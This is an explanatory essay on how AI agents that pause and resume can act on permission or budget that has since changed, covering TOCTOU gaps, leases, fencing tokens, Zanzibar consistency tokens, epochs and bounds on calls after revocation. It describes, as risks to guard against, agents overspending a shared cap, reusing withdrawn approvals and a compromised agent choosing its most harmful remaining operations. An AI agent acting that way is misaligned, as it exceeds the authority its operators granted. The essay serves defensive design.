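# Stale authorisation and budget limits for AI agents that pause and resume

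## How a paused agent comes to act on old permission

Stale authorisation is permission that was valid when a system checked or saved it but no longer holds when the system acts. The problem predates AI agents. A machine that shares storage with other machines can stall, lose its right to write, and then resume and write anyway. AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through other software, have the same problem when they pause partway through a task and resume later. An agent might search a catalogue, ask a manager to confirm a purchase, wait until Monday and then place the order. By Monday the manager may have withdrawn the permission, or another agent may have spent the money, and the first agent's saved notes will not include either change.

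The obvious remedy is for the agent to check again before acting. The main difficulties are deciding what to check, finding the source that holds the correct answer, and knowing how much can still change between the second check and the action.

### What makes an agent pause, and what it saves

Some pauses are deliberate waits for a person. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* describes how these work in the company's toolkit for building agents. A developer marks a tool, such as one that cancels orders, as needing approval. When the model calls that tool, the toolkit looks for a stored decision. If it finds none, it withholds the call and returns a list of pending requests at the end of the turn. The application can then save the state to a database and shut down. Once a person has approved or rejected each request, the application passes the saved state back in, and the run continues from where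 it stopped. OpenAI's *Running agents* tells developers to treat an approval as a paused run, not as a new turn. This keeps the history consistent, but it also means the agent resumes with all of its earlier state. The actions that wait for a person tend to be consequential. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* lists payments, deletions and messages to outsiders.

An agent also pauses when it schedules a job for later and goes idle, or when it crashes. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a coding agent that saves each message, tool use and result to a file on the user's machine as it works, so that the user can resume the session later. An agent may resume on a different machine, in which case Anthropic advises developers to copy the session records to shared storage.

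What the agent saves varies by product, but it nearly always includes the conversation, the plan it contains and the results of earlier tool calls. The state that OpenAI's toolkit saves also includes approvals, usage figures and any data the application has attached to the run. The guide warns developers not to put secrets in that attached data unless they want them saved with it, because a credential stored there can remain in a file for as long as the pause lasts. If the person chose "always approve" for a tool, that decision also survives saving and resuming. In Claude Code, a user's approval for file changes lasts only until the session ends. But when a user resumes a session directly from the terminal, Claude Code usually restores the session's permission mode, which sets how much the agent may do without asking. According to Anthropic, a goal that was still active also carries over,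 but its turn count, timer and baseline for measuring model usage all reset. Anyone who wants to cap the cost of the whole goal would have to track the total elsewhere.

Dedicated workflow engines go further and rebuild a program's progress step by step, but no product of this kind can save the state of outside systems. Anthropic states that checkpoints (saved copies of state the agent can return to) do not cover actions on remote databases, services or deployments. Restoring an earlier state does not withdraw an order that has already reached a shop.

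### Grant, approval, token and budget

People use "permission" for at least four things. A grant is the record that a person or organisation has given an agent certain authority under stated conditions. For example, the purchasing agents may spend up to $1,000 in total on office equipment until the end of the month. An approval is a person's explicit confirmation of a particular action, such as one order from one supplier. Zhou and Zhang (2026) make much the same distinction in their survey of the field, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, and add that an approval can widen a grant.

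A token is data that an agent presents to show that it holds a grant. The receiving service is the system that reads the token and where the action takes effect, such as a bank, shop or database. A budget is the amount that a grant allows, less what the agents have already spent or set aside. The ledger is the authoritative record of those sums.

A paused agent holds copies of information from the grant and the ledger, and the originals can change before it resumes. Its token records the grant as it stood on the day of issue, and its saved balance is a copy of one line of the ledger. Either can be accurate when made and out of date when the agent uses it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) separates authentication, which establishes who is asking, from authorisation, which settles whether that party may do this particular thing.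 An agent with a valid token can therefore be authenticated but not authorised for the action it is about to take.

An agent that saves only the fact that an action was allowed cannot tell whether that permission survives a later revocation, because that can depend on who granted it. *ResidualAuth* (2026) shows this with a test case in which an administrator gives a manager the right to operate a message channel, and the manager passes that right to an agent. The agent then receives a second grant for the same channel, either directly from the administrator or from the manager again. In both versions, the agent may post at the time of saving. Much later, the administrator withdraws the manager's right, and the agent tries to post. It still may if the second grant came directly from the administrator, but not if both grants came through the manager.

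### Two agents and a $1,000 cap

Suppose a company runs two purchasing agents, A and B, under a single grant with a shared cap of $1,000. On Friday A spends $300, saves the note "remaining $700" and pauses. Over the weekend B spends $400, and a manager lowers the cap to $800. On Monday A resumes and tries to buy something for $600.

| When | What happens | Cap | Spent by A and B | Really left | A's note |
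|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friday | A spends $300, saves its note and pauses | $1,000 | $300 | $700 | $700 |
| Weekend | B spends $400 | $1,000 | $700 | $300 | $700 |
| Weekend | The manager lowers the cap | $800 | $700 | $100 | $700 |
| Monday | A resumes and wants to spend $600 | $800 | $700 | $100 | $700 |

According to A's note, the purchase would leave $100 in the budget. In fact, only $100 is left before the purchase, which would bring total spending to $1,300. That is $500 over the new cap and $300 over the old one. A calculated and recorded the balance correctly on Friday, but the balance has changed since then.

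Two independent changes happened here, and either would have ruled out the purchase. B's spending alone would have left $300, and the manager's cut alone would have left $500. If A refreshed only one of these facts, it could still overspend. If it looked up the new cap but counted only its own spending, it would find $500 available and could take the total to $1,200. If it looked up the spending but kept the old cap, it would find $300 available and could take the total to $1,000, which is $200 more than the manager now allows.

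### The gap between checking and acting

Security engineers call the underlying flaw time of check to time of use, or TOCTOU. A program checks a condition and then acts as if it still held, although something has changed it in between. This can happen without a pause. If both agents are awake on Monday and read the ledger correctly, each sees $100 left. If each then buys something for $80, the total reaches $860, which is $60 over the limit, even though neither agent relied on an old note. Zhou and Zhang reach the usual conclusion for shared limits, that checking what remains and setting part of it aside must happen as one indivisible step.

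Lilienthal and Hong (2025) describe *Mind the Gap* as the first study of this flaw in agents built on language models. They started from AgentDojo, a collection of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks, and kept the 66 that needed at least two tool calls and did not involve planted malicious instructions. They labelled 56 of these by hand as open to the flaw, because an earlier call read something, such as a calendar, and a later call relied on it being unchanged. They named the result TOCTOU-Bench and tried three defences on it, with GPT-4o as the main model.

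Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky plans cut the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. A monitor that looked for dangerous pairs of tool calls caught 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions and 14% of those in the agent's own plans. The third defence fused two risky calls into one operation. With all three defences in place, the flaw appeared in 8% of the action sequences that the agent carried out, down from 12%. If each of the 66 tasks ran once, that is a difference of about three runs, which is too few to give much confidence in the improvement.

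Fusing had a larger effect on the length of the gap, which fell from an average of 1.77 seconds to 0.08. This is probably the study's most useful result for an agent that pauses, but it needs some adapting. A single operation can't span the weekend between Friday's check and Monday's purchase, but a tool can discard Friday's check and run a new one in the same operation as the purchase. The benchmark does not test this approach, and it covers changed data in general but hardly any changes in permission.

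### How permission goes stale

The purchasing agents could lose their authority in at least seven ways while A is asleep:

- The grant expires. It ran until Sunday night, and A resumes on Monday morning.
- Someone revokes it. This takes more than switching the agent off: *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) points to queue entries, scheduled jobs and separately issued credentials that can outlive the agent's own process, and to prepared operations that can still go through after someone has revoked the token.
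- The policy changes, as when the manager lowers the cap.
- The target changes. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) gives the case of an agent that saves a list of current employees who may receive sensitive documents. One of them leaves the company, the agent returns to its earlier checkpoint, and the next document goes to a former employee. For A, the equivalent might be a supplier that has changed hands.
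- The task ends. A colleague bought the equipment in person on Saturday. Nobody thought to revoke anything, but the reason for the grant has gone.
- The agent has already used the approval. A sent the order just before a crash, the shop accepted it, and the confirmation never reached A's saved state. On Monday A finds an approved purchase apparently still to be made.
- Other agents spend the budget, as B did.

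The standard way to prevent an approval from being used twice is an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same across retries so that the receiving service carries out the action only once. Zhou and Zhang explain why this is less reliable with agents. An ordinary program repeats the same request, but an agent may respond to a timeout by making a new plan, splitting the order or switching to another tool, so the second attempt no longer carries the first one's identifier.

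Expiry is the only one of the seven that A can reliably detect from its own saved state, provided it has a correct clock and a copy of the end date. A may also have a record of using an approval, if the crash came late enough for it to save one. The other changes were recorded only in systems that A doesn't keep.

Comparing old values with new ones can also miss a change. Suppose the manager had cut the cap to $800 on Saturday and restored it to $1,000 on Sunday. On Monday A would see the same figure as on Friday and might conclude that nothing had happened. Many systems guard against this with an epoch, a number that rises whenever a grant or policy changes, so that an older copy can be recognised by its lower number. *Matoi* (2026) describes software for rechecking the evidence behind an agent's permission. In that software, earlier evidence about a value may apply again when the value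 returns to its old state, but the earlier epoch does not come back, so A would still have to obtain its authority afresh.

### Why an unexpired token does not settle the matter

A resuming agent can act on old permission even if its token is still in date. Surapani and colleagues call it "authorization decay" when authority that was valid at one point becomes stale, excessive or ambiguous as the work goes on, because the task finishes, the user changes the instructions, or the data involved becomes more sensitive. Expiry dates are the most familiar protection against old permission, but they don't track these changes. A token can have hours left when the task is already complete, or it can run out in the middle of legitimate work, and the agent then obtains a new one without anybody reconsidering what the work was for.

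Their review therefore recommends that systems track more than the token's lifetime: how long the task should last, when the approval was given, when the system last checked the policy, how far the workflow has got, how many times the agent has acted, and whether anyone has revoked the grant. A call that was proper as the first step of a task may be improper as the fiftieth. For agent A on Monday, the date of the last policy check would reveal the problem, since Friday's check came before the manager's cut. But the list omits balances shared with other agents, and A's count of its own actions would not include B's $400. Zhou and Zhang address this gap, stating that a valid credential cannot establish whether an action is still authorised, since another agent may have spent the full amount.

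Both works are surveys, and neither measures how often agents act on outdated permission. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) provides some experimental evidence. It tested what happens when authority changes while an agent recovers from a failure. The changes included revocation, expiry, a new scope or policy, and an authorisation service that could not be reached. A version of the system with fixed checks rejected none of the 112 operations that relied on outdated authority, while a version that consulted the current authorisation before each sensitive operation rejected all of them. This difference is not very surprising, because a check that never consults the current record cannot detect a change in it. The second version also let legitimate recovery finish in all 16 cases where authority still held and in all 16 where the agent first had to refresh old evidence. This result is more informative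 because it shows that the second version did not simply block everything. The tests were scripted and ran on local machines, and they did not cover revocation across many services at production scale.

When every check means asking a person, Surapani and colleagues warn, too many requests wear people out and lead them to tick a box that approves everything from then on. That creates the kind of broad, long-lived permission that goes stale. Automatic checks avoid the fatigue, but their answers can still be out of date by the time A's order arrives. Something can change while the order is on its way, and A may itself stall between consulting the ledger and sending the order. Designers of distributed storage faced this problem earlier. They limited how long a machine could rely on an old answer by using leases, which are rights that expire unless the holder renews them. They also put the last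 check in the receiving service, which can use a fencing token, a number that rises with each new holder of the right, to recognise and refuse a late request.

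## Leases, fencing tokens and Zanzibar's consistency tokens

Leases come from the shared file systems of the 1980s. Workstations kept local copies of files (caches) to avoid fetching them from the server every time. A copy became outdated when someone changed the original, so a server that kept copies up to date had to contact every workstation with a copy before accepting a change. If a workstation did not respond, the server could not determine whether it had crashed or had lost its connection and was still using the old copy. Waiting could let one broken machine block everybody's changes indefinitely, but going ahead could leave someone working from an outdated file.

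In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) proposed that the server grant the workstation a time-limited lease with each file. The lease is a promise that nobody will change the file during that time unless the workstation agrees. Their example is a program file with a ten-second lease. Five seconds later, the workstation can run the program again from its copy without asking the server. After ten seconds, it must check with the server. If an administrator installs a new version before the lease expires, the server asks every leaseholder to agree, and each discards its copy when it agrees. If a workstation doesn't answer, the server waits for its lease to expire and then makes the change. This limits the delay to ten seconds, and the server doesn't need to find out why the workstation didn't answer.

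To reopen a file without contacting the server, a workstation also needs a copy of the record of who may open it, and Gray and Cheriton required a lease on that copy too. Changing the record counted as a write, so withdrawing somebody's access would also have to wait until the leaseholders agreed or their leases ran out. In Agent A's case, the manager's cut takes effect in the ledger on Saturday, but nothing sets a time by which A must stop using its Friday note.

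### How long a lease should last

A short lease limits the wait when a workstation fails. It also helps the server recover from a crash, because the server must still honour the leases it granted before the crash. The simplest way to do this is to record only the longest term it has granted and delay all changes for that long after restarting. A long lease reduces the number of messages, but the server must then seek agreement to a change from workstations that may have stopped using the file long ago.

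The holder never gets the full term. Gray and Cheriton give the usable part as:

t_c = max(0, t_s − (m_prop + 2·m_proc) − ε)

Here t_s is the lease term as the server counts it, and t_c is how long the holder can rely on it. The message carrying the lease takes m_prop to travel and m_proc to process at each end, and ε allows for disagreement between the two clocks. If the server grants 10 seconds, travel takes 0.05 seconds, processing takes 0.01 seconds at each end and the clock allowance is 0.1 seconds, the holder can rely on 9.83 seconds. A very short lease can be worse than none. With a term of 0.1 seconds, the same deductions leave the holder no time, yet the server must still hold back changes for the full 0.1 seconds.

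Gray and Cheriton tested their model on a trace of one workstation that read files 0.864 times a second while recompiling a file server. In the model, renewal traffic is proportional to 1/(1 + R·t_c), where R is the rate of reading, so a ten-second lease should cut it to about a tenth. The results agreed with the model. Total server traffic fell by 27%, to only 4.5% above the level with a lease that never expires, so there was little reason to choose a longer term. But the trace contained no changes to shared files, so the estimates for shared files come only from the model.

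In the model, a lease saves messages only if 2R is greater than S·W, where W is the rate at which each client writes and S is the number of caches that share the file. The two purchasing agents' shared balance doesn't meet this condition. Each purchase reads the balance once and changes it once, so R equals W, and since S is two, the two sides are equal. The terms of the grant are a better candidate for a lease, because agents read them often and managers rarely change them. How long a lease should last also depends on how much the agent can do before it ends, so some designs limit the number of uses too.

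Leases rely on clocks. If the server's clock runs fast or the holder's runs slow, the server may allow a change while the holder is still using its copy. The opposite errors only cause extra messages. Gray and Cheriton's design requires clocks that drift apart by no more than a known amount, which lets the server send the lease term as a duration. A duration is risky for an agent that saves its state. If the agent saves "eight seconds left" on Friday and restores it on Monday, it will treat the lease as valid for another eight seconds, though it ended days earlier. The agent should instead save the time at which the lease ends and check it against a reliable clock when it resumes.

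### Stopping after the last check

Gray and Cheriton's server both granted the leases and made the changes, so it could delay a change until the leases had expired. Many later systems split these jobs between a lock service, which decides who may write, and a storage service, which does the writing. *How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) shows how this arrangement can fail even with a perfect lock service. A program obtains a lease on a file, reads the file and edits it, but pauses before writing it back. Many programming languages pause programs occasionally to reclaim memory, and some of these pauses have lasted several minutes. The lease expires during the pause, and a second program obtains it and writes its own version. The first program then resumes where it left off and overwrites the newer version. HBase, a distributed database, once had this bug.

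Checking the lease again just before writing doesn't solve the problem, because the program can pause between the check and the write. Using a language without long garbage-collection pauses doesn't solve it either, because a slow disk, an overloaded processor or an operator's stop signal can also pause the program. Even if the program never pauses, a write sent before the lease expires can arrive after it has expired. Kleppmann cites an incident at GitHub in which the network delayed packets for about 90 seconds.

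The formula for the usable term subtracts the time the lease takes to reach the holder, but not this delay between the holder's last check and the arrival of its write. A larger allowance would make the failure rarer, but Kleppmann argues that pauses and network delays have no dependable upper limit.

Agent A's weekend pause is easy to handle, because any clock will show on Monday that Friday's lease has ended. It is harder to handle a stall of a few seconds on Monday, after A has finished its checks and just before its order reaches the bank.

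### Fencing tokens

Kleppmann's remedy leaves the holder's sense of time out of it. Each time the lock service grants the lease, it also issues a fencing token, a number higher than any before it. The holder attaches the number to every request:

1. Holder 1 obtains the lease and the number 33. It pauses, and the lease expires.
2. Holder 2 obtains the lease and the number 34.
3. Holder 2 sends its write with 34. The storage service carries it out and records 34 as the highest number it has seen.
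4. Holder 1 resumes and sends its write with 33. The storage service compares 33 with 34 and refuses.

Holder 1 does not need to detect that its lease has expired. The protection comes entirely from the comparison in step 4, so the storage service that receives the write must make it. If the storage service ignores the numbers, holder 1's late write still goes through, even when the lock service issues them correctly.

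Fencing also depends on the order in which requests reach the storage service. If holder 1 resumes after holder 2 has obtained the lease but before holder 2 has contacted the service, the highest token the service has recorded is still 33, so it accepts holder 1's late write. Holder 2 may then overwrite that write or build on it, depending on when it reads the file. Kleppmann advises using fencing tokens on all access under the lock, which should include reads. If holder 2's first read carries token 34 and the service records it, the service will refuse any later write with 33.

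Fencing tokens also provide no protection when nobody takes over. If the manager withdraws A's permission without giving it to another agent, the shop or bank has seen no number higher than A's, so it still accepts A's number. To stop A, the manager must raise the number when it withdraws permission, and the shop or bank must receive the new number.

Google was using a form of fencing a decade earlier. *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) describes a lock service that other Google systems used to choose one machine as leader. A new leader could send with each write a count of how often the lock had changed hands, and the file server could reject any write whose count was too low. Burrows says this required one extra parameter, for the count, and two added statements, one to acquire the lock and an "if" in the file server.

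Chubby's fuller version was the sequencer, a short piece of data containing the lock's name, its mode (exclusive or shared) and a generation number that rises each time the lock goes from free to held. The receiving server can check a sequencer against Chubby's own records or, if it keeps no connection to Chubby, against the latest sequencer it has received. The first method can catch the early write in the example above, because Chubby has a record of holder 2 before the file server does. The second method misses that write, as Kleppmann's storage service does.

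Burrows knew that many existing servers would not check sequencers soon, so Chubby also offered a lock-delay. If a lock's holder failed or became unreachable, no other client could take the lock for a set period, up to a minute, to give late requests time to arrive. Burrows calls this imperfect, and it would not help with an agent that can resume after a weekend.

### The Redlock dispute

Kleppmann's article was mainly a criticism of Redlock, a locking algorithm for the data store Redis. A program using Redlock requests the same lock from several independent Redis servers, typically five, and holds it once a majority grant it. Each lock comes with a random value, and Kleppmann objected that random values have no order, so a storage service cannot use them to determine which of two locks is newer. He also argued that Redlock is safe only if clock errors and delays stay within limits. If one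 server's clock jumps forward, that server releases the lock early, and a second program can obtain a majority while the first is still working.

Redlock's designer, Salvatore Sanfilippo (antirez, 2016), replied the next day that a program using Redlock reads the clock before and after collecting the lock, and gives up if too much time has passed. A pause while the replies are on their way therefore does no harm, which seems a good answer to one of Kleppmann's examples. A pause after the second reading can still do harm, but he noted that this is true of every lock that expires. He also thought it reasonable to expect computers to measure a few seconds to within, say, 10%. He accepted that Redis should switch to a clock that administrators and time servers cannot set back.

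He disagreed more sharply about fencing tokens. He argued that people use locks precisely when the resource has no protection of its own. If the resource can refuse late writes, he saw no clear reason to need a strong lock as well. He added that many locks protect things that cannot compare numbers, such as physical objects or another company's software interface. Where a comparison is possible, he thought Redlock's random values would do. A program marks the resource with its value before starting work, and its later write succeeds only if the mark is still there.

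For permissions, the lack of order is a weakness in that proposal. Suppose holder 1 obtains its lock and pauses before marking the resource. Holder 2 then obtains the lock and marks the resource. When holder 1 resumes, it replaces that mark with its own and writes successfully, and holder 2's write fails. The file may be intact because only one write went through, but that write came from the holder whose right had ended. If the marks had been increasing numbers, the storage service would have refused holder 1's.

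His point about other companies' software is harder to answer, and it applies to agents. An office supplier has no reason to check a number issued by its customer. The random-value method has the same problem, because it also needs the resource to make a comparison. A company can send its agents' orders through its own payment service, which checks the number before sending any money. That service then acts as the receiving service, although it cannot recall a payment it has sent.

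Kleppmann acknowledged some good points in the reply but kept his conclusions. A later guide, *The Redlock Algorithm*, considers Redlock reasonable for most applications, but recommends fencing or a stronger kind of lock service where a violation would cause catastrophic damage to data. Kleppmann's test is what happens when the lock fails. A company can tolerate an extra email but perhaps not an extra payment, so spending above its limit probably belongs with the serious cases.

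### Zanzibar and the "new enemy" problem

Fencing establishes which of two holders came later. Google faced a related problem when it built a single permission service for products such as Drive, Calendar and YouTube. It had to decide how old a copy of the permissions could be when a service checked it. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Cáceres et al., 2019) describes the system, which stores more than two trillion access control lists, the records of who may do what to which object. The system keeps copies in tens of data centres around the world so that it can answer quickly, but a nearby copy may be slightly out of date.

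The delay can expose new material to someone who has just lost access, which Pang and colleagues call the "new enemy" problem. In one of their examples, Alice removes Bob from a document's access list and then asks Charlie to add new text. If the service checks Bob's access against an old copy of the list, Bob can read the new text. In another, Alice removes Bob from a folder and then asks Charlie to move documents into it. Those documents take their permissions from the folder, so Bob may be able to read them if the service mixes up the order of the two changes.

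Zanzibar stores its permission lists in Spanner, Google's worldwide database, which gives each change a timestamp. A change that leads to another gets the earlier timestamp, even if the two happen on different continents. Each check uses a snapshot of the permissions exactly as they stood at one timestamp, so it can't include the later of two connected changes without the earlier one.

The snapshot must also be recent enough. Pang and colleagues ensure this with a token called a zookie, which contains a timestamp that other programs cannot read or easily forge. When Charlie saves his text, the document service asks Zanzibar whether he is allowed to. If he is, Zanzibar returns a zookie with the current timestamp, and the service stores it with the text. When Bob later tries to open the document, the service sends Zanzibar the zookie when it asks whether he has access. Zanzibar may use any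 snapshot at least as recent as the zookie's timestamp. Alice removed Bob before Charlie saved the text, so every such snapshot includes the removal.

Zanzibar could check the latest permissions every time, but its data centres would then have to coordinate across the world, which would be slower and more likely to fail. Its consistency token, the zookie, lets it answer most checks from a nearby copy of the permissions. Zanzibar answers more than 95% of checks within 10 milliseconds.

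### "At least as fresh" and "the latest"

The guarantee still allows a check to use outdated permissions, which matters for agents. Suppose Charlie saves his text at 10:05 and Alice removes Bob at 10:10. A check at 10:11 may still use the permissions from 10:05, which would let Bob read the document a little longer. This is often acceptable for documents because Bob was allowed to read that version when Charlie saved it.

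A paused agent could be wrong by much more. If A saves a zookie with its note on Friday and presents the zookie on Monday, it asks for permissions at least as fresh as Friday's. Friday's permissions, which still contain the $1,000 cap, meet that condition. Zanzibar would probably use more recent permissions, but the zookie doesn't require it to.

Zanzibar also returns a new zookie when somebody changes a permission. If the software that resumes A passed on the zookie from the manager's cut, A's check would have to include the lower cap. But somebody would have to deliver that zookie, and it would not guarantee that the check included a further change on Sunday. A resumed agent usually doesn't know which changes it has missed, so it needs the latest state and should wait if it cannot get it.

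Zanzibar already does this when a user wants to change content rather than read it. The service sends a check without a zookie, and Zanzibar uses the latest snapshot. A purchase is closer to changing a document than to reading one. The extra delay also matters less for an order that has been waiting since Friday.

Even the latest snapshot can be out of date by the time the action happens. Pang and colleagues do not require the check and the change to the document to be in the same database transaction, so somebody could withdraw permission between them. For A's purchase, the company would want to make the final check and record the payment in one transaction.

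### Comparing values and comparing epochs

The final check still needs a value to compare, and Chubby provides two that can show whether a file has changed. One is a checksum, a short value calculated from the file's contents. The other is a generation number, which works like an epoch and increases with each write to the file.

If a user changes the text and then restores it, an old copy is correct again, so the checksum is the more useful guide to whether that copy can be reused. But restoring a permission doesn't necessarily restore approvals given before it was suspended. Suppose the manager suspends the purchasing grant on Saturday because of doubts about a supplier, then reactivates it on Sunday for other purchases only. A finds that its saved status and the current status are both "active", and sends the doubtful supplier an order that the manager approved on Friday. If the grant's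 epoch was 7 on Friday, the suspension raised it to 8 and the reactivation to 9, so A's order with epoch 7 would be detectably out of date.

The main example in *Matoi* is a support agent that wants to refund $73. An analysis of what the refund will do depends on facts such as the amount and where the notification goes. If the single-refund limit falls from $80 to $40, the analysis is still correct but the refund is no longer allowed. Under the paper's rule, restoring a value does not revive old authority. The rule also covers money already spent, and enforcing it requires a durable history or a number that only increases.

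The project's original prototype does not follow this rule. It compares current values, so restoring the old values can make an earlier lease usable again, as the paper reports. This mistake is easy to make because comparing values passes every test in which a change is not reversed.

An epoch can also stay the same after a relevant change if it belongs to the wrong record. In Chubby, each file names the lists that control access to it and has a number that rises when somebody changes those names. The lists are separate files, so removing a person from a list raises the list's number but not the number of the file it protects. The purchasing grant could have the same fault if the cap were in a separate policy record. The company would then have to raise the grant's epoch whenever that record changed, or check the epochs of both records. CapLease, a system that counts the uses of an approval,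 also includes an epoch for the policy.

### Agent A's purchase with an epoch check

Return to the original weekend, in which the manager lowers the cap once and B spends $400. The company sends all orders through its own payment service, which can read and update the ledger in a single transaction. The grant has epoch 7 on Friday, and the manager's cut raises it to 8. On Monday the payment service requires A's epoch to match the current one and then checks the balance:

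| A's order on Monday | A's epoch | Current epoch | Left under the cap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $600, from Friday's note | 7 | 8 | $100 | Refused: old epoch |
| $600, under the new terms | 8 | 8 | $100 | Refused: too little money |
| $80, under the new terms | 8 | 8 | $100 | Accepted: $20 left |

In the second row, B's purchase changed the balance but not the grant, so A can hold the current epoch and still try to overspend. It makes more sense to use the epoch for the grant's terms and read the balance directly. Raising the epoch after every purchase would invalidate whatever A was preparing each time B placed an order, even when there was plenty of money for both. If B also sends an $80 order on Monday, the transactions take effect one after the other, leaving only $20 for the second.

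A's response to a refusal matters just as much. If its software automatically fetches epoch 8 and resends the order, an $80 order that a manager approved under epoch 7 would go through although nobody had considered it under the new terms. The approval should therefore record the epoch under which the manager gave it, and a mismatch should send the order back for a new decision, which can be automatic if the policy allows it. This will sometimes delay a harmless purchase, for example when the manager has only corrected a spelling mistake in the grant. The company can reduce such delays by raising the epoch only for changes that affect what the agents may do.

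*Matoi* provides some evidence for putting these checks in one transaction. In 60 test runs, two workers each tried to make a $73 refund from a shared $100 budget, and exactly one succeeded each time. In other runs, permission was revoked after a refund but before the follow-up notification. The refund stood, and the system blocked the notification. The scripts and expected results both came from the project itself, the payments were simulated, and the work has not been peer reviewed. But the tests show that the design works as intended in a small system where permissions, budget and payments share one database.

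These mechanisms offer less guidance on a payment that leaves the company. When *Matoi* tested its method on real actions at GitHub, it could check permission immediately before sending a request but could not make GitHub check again on arrival, so a revocation a moment later could not stop the request. Where the receiving service will not take part, *Matoi* leaves the company to either accept a stated period in which withdrawn permission may still work or stop the agent from reusing old permission automatically on that route.

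## How many calls get through after permission is withdrawn

A company that lets withdrawn permission keep working for a stated period needs to know how much an agent can do in that period. A minute's delay rarely matters with a person, who gets only 60 requests through at one a second, but a program that makes 10,000 calls a second gets 600,000 through. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) starts from this difference and uses a simulation to compare four ways of ending an agent's permission.

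Parakhin, an engineer at the identity-software company Okta, borrows the approach from processor design. Each core of a processor keeps copies of shared memory, and when one core changes a value, the others must stop using their old copies. Similarly, an agent's token is a copy of a grant and has to stop working when the grant is revoked. The simulation counts the operations an agent carries out between the revocation and the point when its token stops working.

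### Four ways to end a permission

In the main scenario, a single agent updates sales records at a constant 100 operations per tick. A tick is the simulator's unit of time and can stand for any duration. The authority, meaning the system that keeps the record of grants, revokes the agent's permission at the very start. The agent then stops in one of four ways:

- With immediate invalidation, the authority sends a message at once, and the agent continues until the message arrives.
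- With check on use, the agent asks the authority whether its permission still holds. Despite the name, it asks at intervals and not before every call.
- With a time-limited lease, the agent continues until the lease expires.
- With a use limit, the agent's credential is good for n operations, after which the agent must obtain a new one.

In the table, v is the agent's speed, d the network delay, c the interval between checks and T the length of the lease.

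| Strategy | Upper bound | Setting | Unauthorised operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate invalidation | v × d | d = 5 ticks | 500 |
| Check on use | v × (d + c) | c = 23 ticks | 2,400 |
| Time-limited lease | v × T | T = 60 ticks | 6,000 |
| Use limit | n | n = 50 | 50 |

The bound for the use limit is the only one that doesn't contain v. Suppose the agent has used k of its n operations when the authority revokes the permission. It can still carry out the remaining n − k, but then it has to ask for a new credential, and the authority refuses because its record shows the revocation. The agent therefore makes at most n − k unauthorised calls, which can't exceed n. With n = 50 and 30 operations already used, at most 20 get through. A faster agent reaches the refusal sooner but gets no extra calls. The worst case, which the simulation uses, is a revocation just after a renewal, when k is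 zero.

The proof assumes that every operation lowers the count and that the agent can't reset it. The limit applies to each credential separately, so three workers with 50 operations each could make 150 calls. An agent that fetches its next batch early to avoid waiting could hold nearly two batches when its permission is revoked.

### Why the result is less striking than it looks

Parakhin calls the drop from 6,000 calls to 50, a factor of 120, the central result. The factor follows directly from the settings. An agent that makes 100 calls per tick makes 50 in half a tick, so the use limit sends it back to the authority 120 times as often as a 60-tick lease does. A half-tick lease would also let 50 calls through. The advantage of the use limit is that it still lets through only 50 calls if the agent suddenly runs ten times faster, whereas the half-tick lease would let through 500.

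All ten runs of this scenario gave identical results because nothing in it was random. They confirm that the program follows the formulas, but they do not test whether the formulas describe a real system. One of the formulas also doesn't match. With a 5-tick delay and a 23-tick interval, check on use should allow up to 100 × (5 + 23) = 2,800 operations. Parakhin gets the 2,400 by using a delay of 1 tick, and then reports an exact match. The order of the four strategies is the same with either figure.

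Frequent renewal can also slow the agent substantially. At n = 50, 2% of operations need a renewal, and at n = 10, 10% do, but these percentages count only messages, not waiting time. If a renewal takes one tick, as Parakhin assumes, and the agent stops while it waits, then at n = 50 it completes 50 operations every 1.5 ticks, or about 33 per tick instead of 100. With a 5-tick renewal, it would complete about nine per tick.

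The ranking of the four methods varies by scenario. In a second scenario, with slower agents, ten banking agents each had a 50% chance of acting in any tick, and the authority withdrew permission from a chain of them at tick 100. The lease, which had 20 ticks left, let through an average of 29.9 operations, compared with 32.3 for a use limit of 60 and 14.9 for immediate invalidation. The use limit lost its earlier lead because slow agents take a long time to use up their operations. In a third scenario, where software revoked permission after detecting a burst of unusual activity, check on use let through about 11 operations and immediate invalidation 108.

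### The same limits on a sleeping agent

None of these scenarios includes a long pause, but the bounds show what effect a long pause would have. Suppose agent A receives a new credential on Friday and pauses before using it. The manager withdraws the whole grant on Saturday, and A resumes on Monday.

Immediate invalidation has trouble here because A can't receive the message. Parakhin notes that if even one agent is offline, the authority must either wait indefinitely or proceed without confirmation. Check on use works if A's software measures the interval with a real clock rather than a saved countdown, because the first call on Monday will then trigger a check. A one-hour lease expired on Friday evening. A credential good for 50 operations is still good for 50 on Monday, and would be after a week or a year.

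A time limit therefore works well for a paused agent and badly for one that makes calls quickly, while a use limit does the reverse. A credential can carry both limits and expire when the agent reaches either, so at most min(n, v × T) calls get through. The table compares a 60-minute limit, a 50-call limit, and the two combined. In the first two rows, the authority revokes the permission just after issuing the credential.

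| Agent | 60 minutes | 50 calls | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes 100 calls a minute | 6,000 | 50 | 50 |
| Makes one call every 10 minutes | 6 | 50, over more than eight hours | 6 |
| Sleeps from Friday to Monday, with permission withdrawn on Saturday | 0 | 50 | 0 |

Parakhin recommends against giving time-limited credentials to agents that make more than about 10 calls a second. That goes too far if it means dropping the time limit, because fast agents can pause too.

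Neither limit measures damage. Fifty purchases of $600 come to $30,000, so the company still needs the ledger to enforce its cap. Parakhin points out that a compromised agent could also choose its 50 most harmful operations. Revocation does not remove what an agent has already read. This matters more for an agent that saves its conversation, because the records it read on Friday are still in its saved state on Monday.

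### Refreshing a token without checking the grant

Many agents' tokens come from OAuth, a standard that lets a person give one program access to their account with another. The program gets an access token, which it presents with each call and which often lasts an hour or less. It may also get a longer-lasting refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens without asking the person again.

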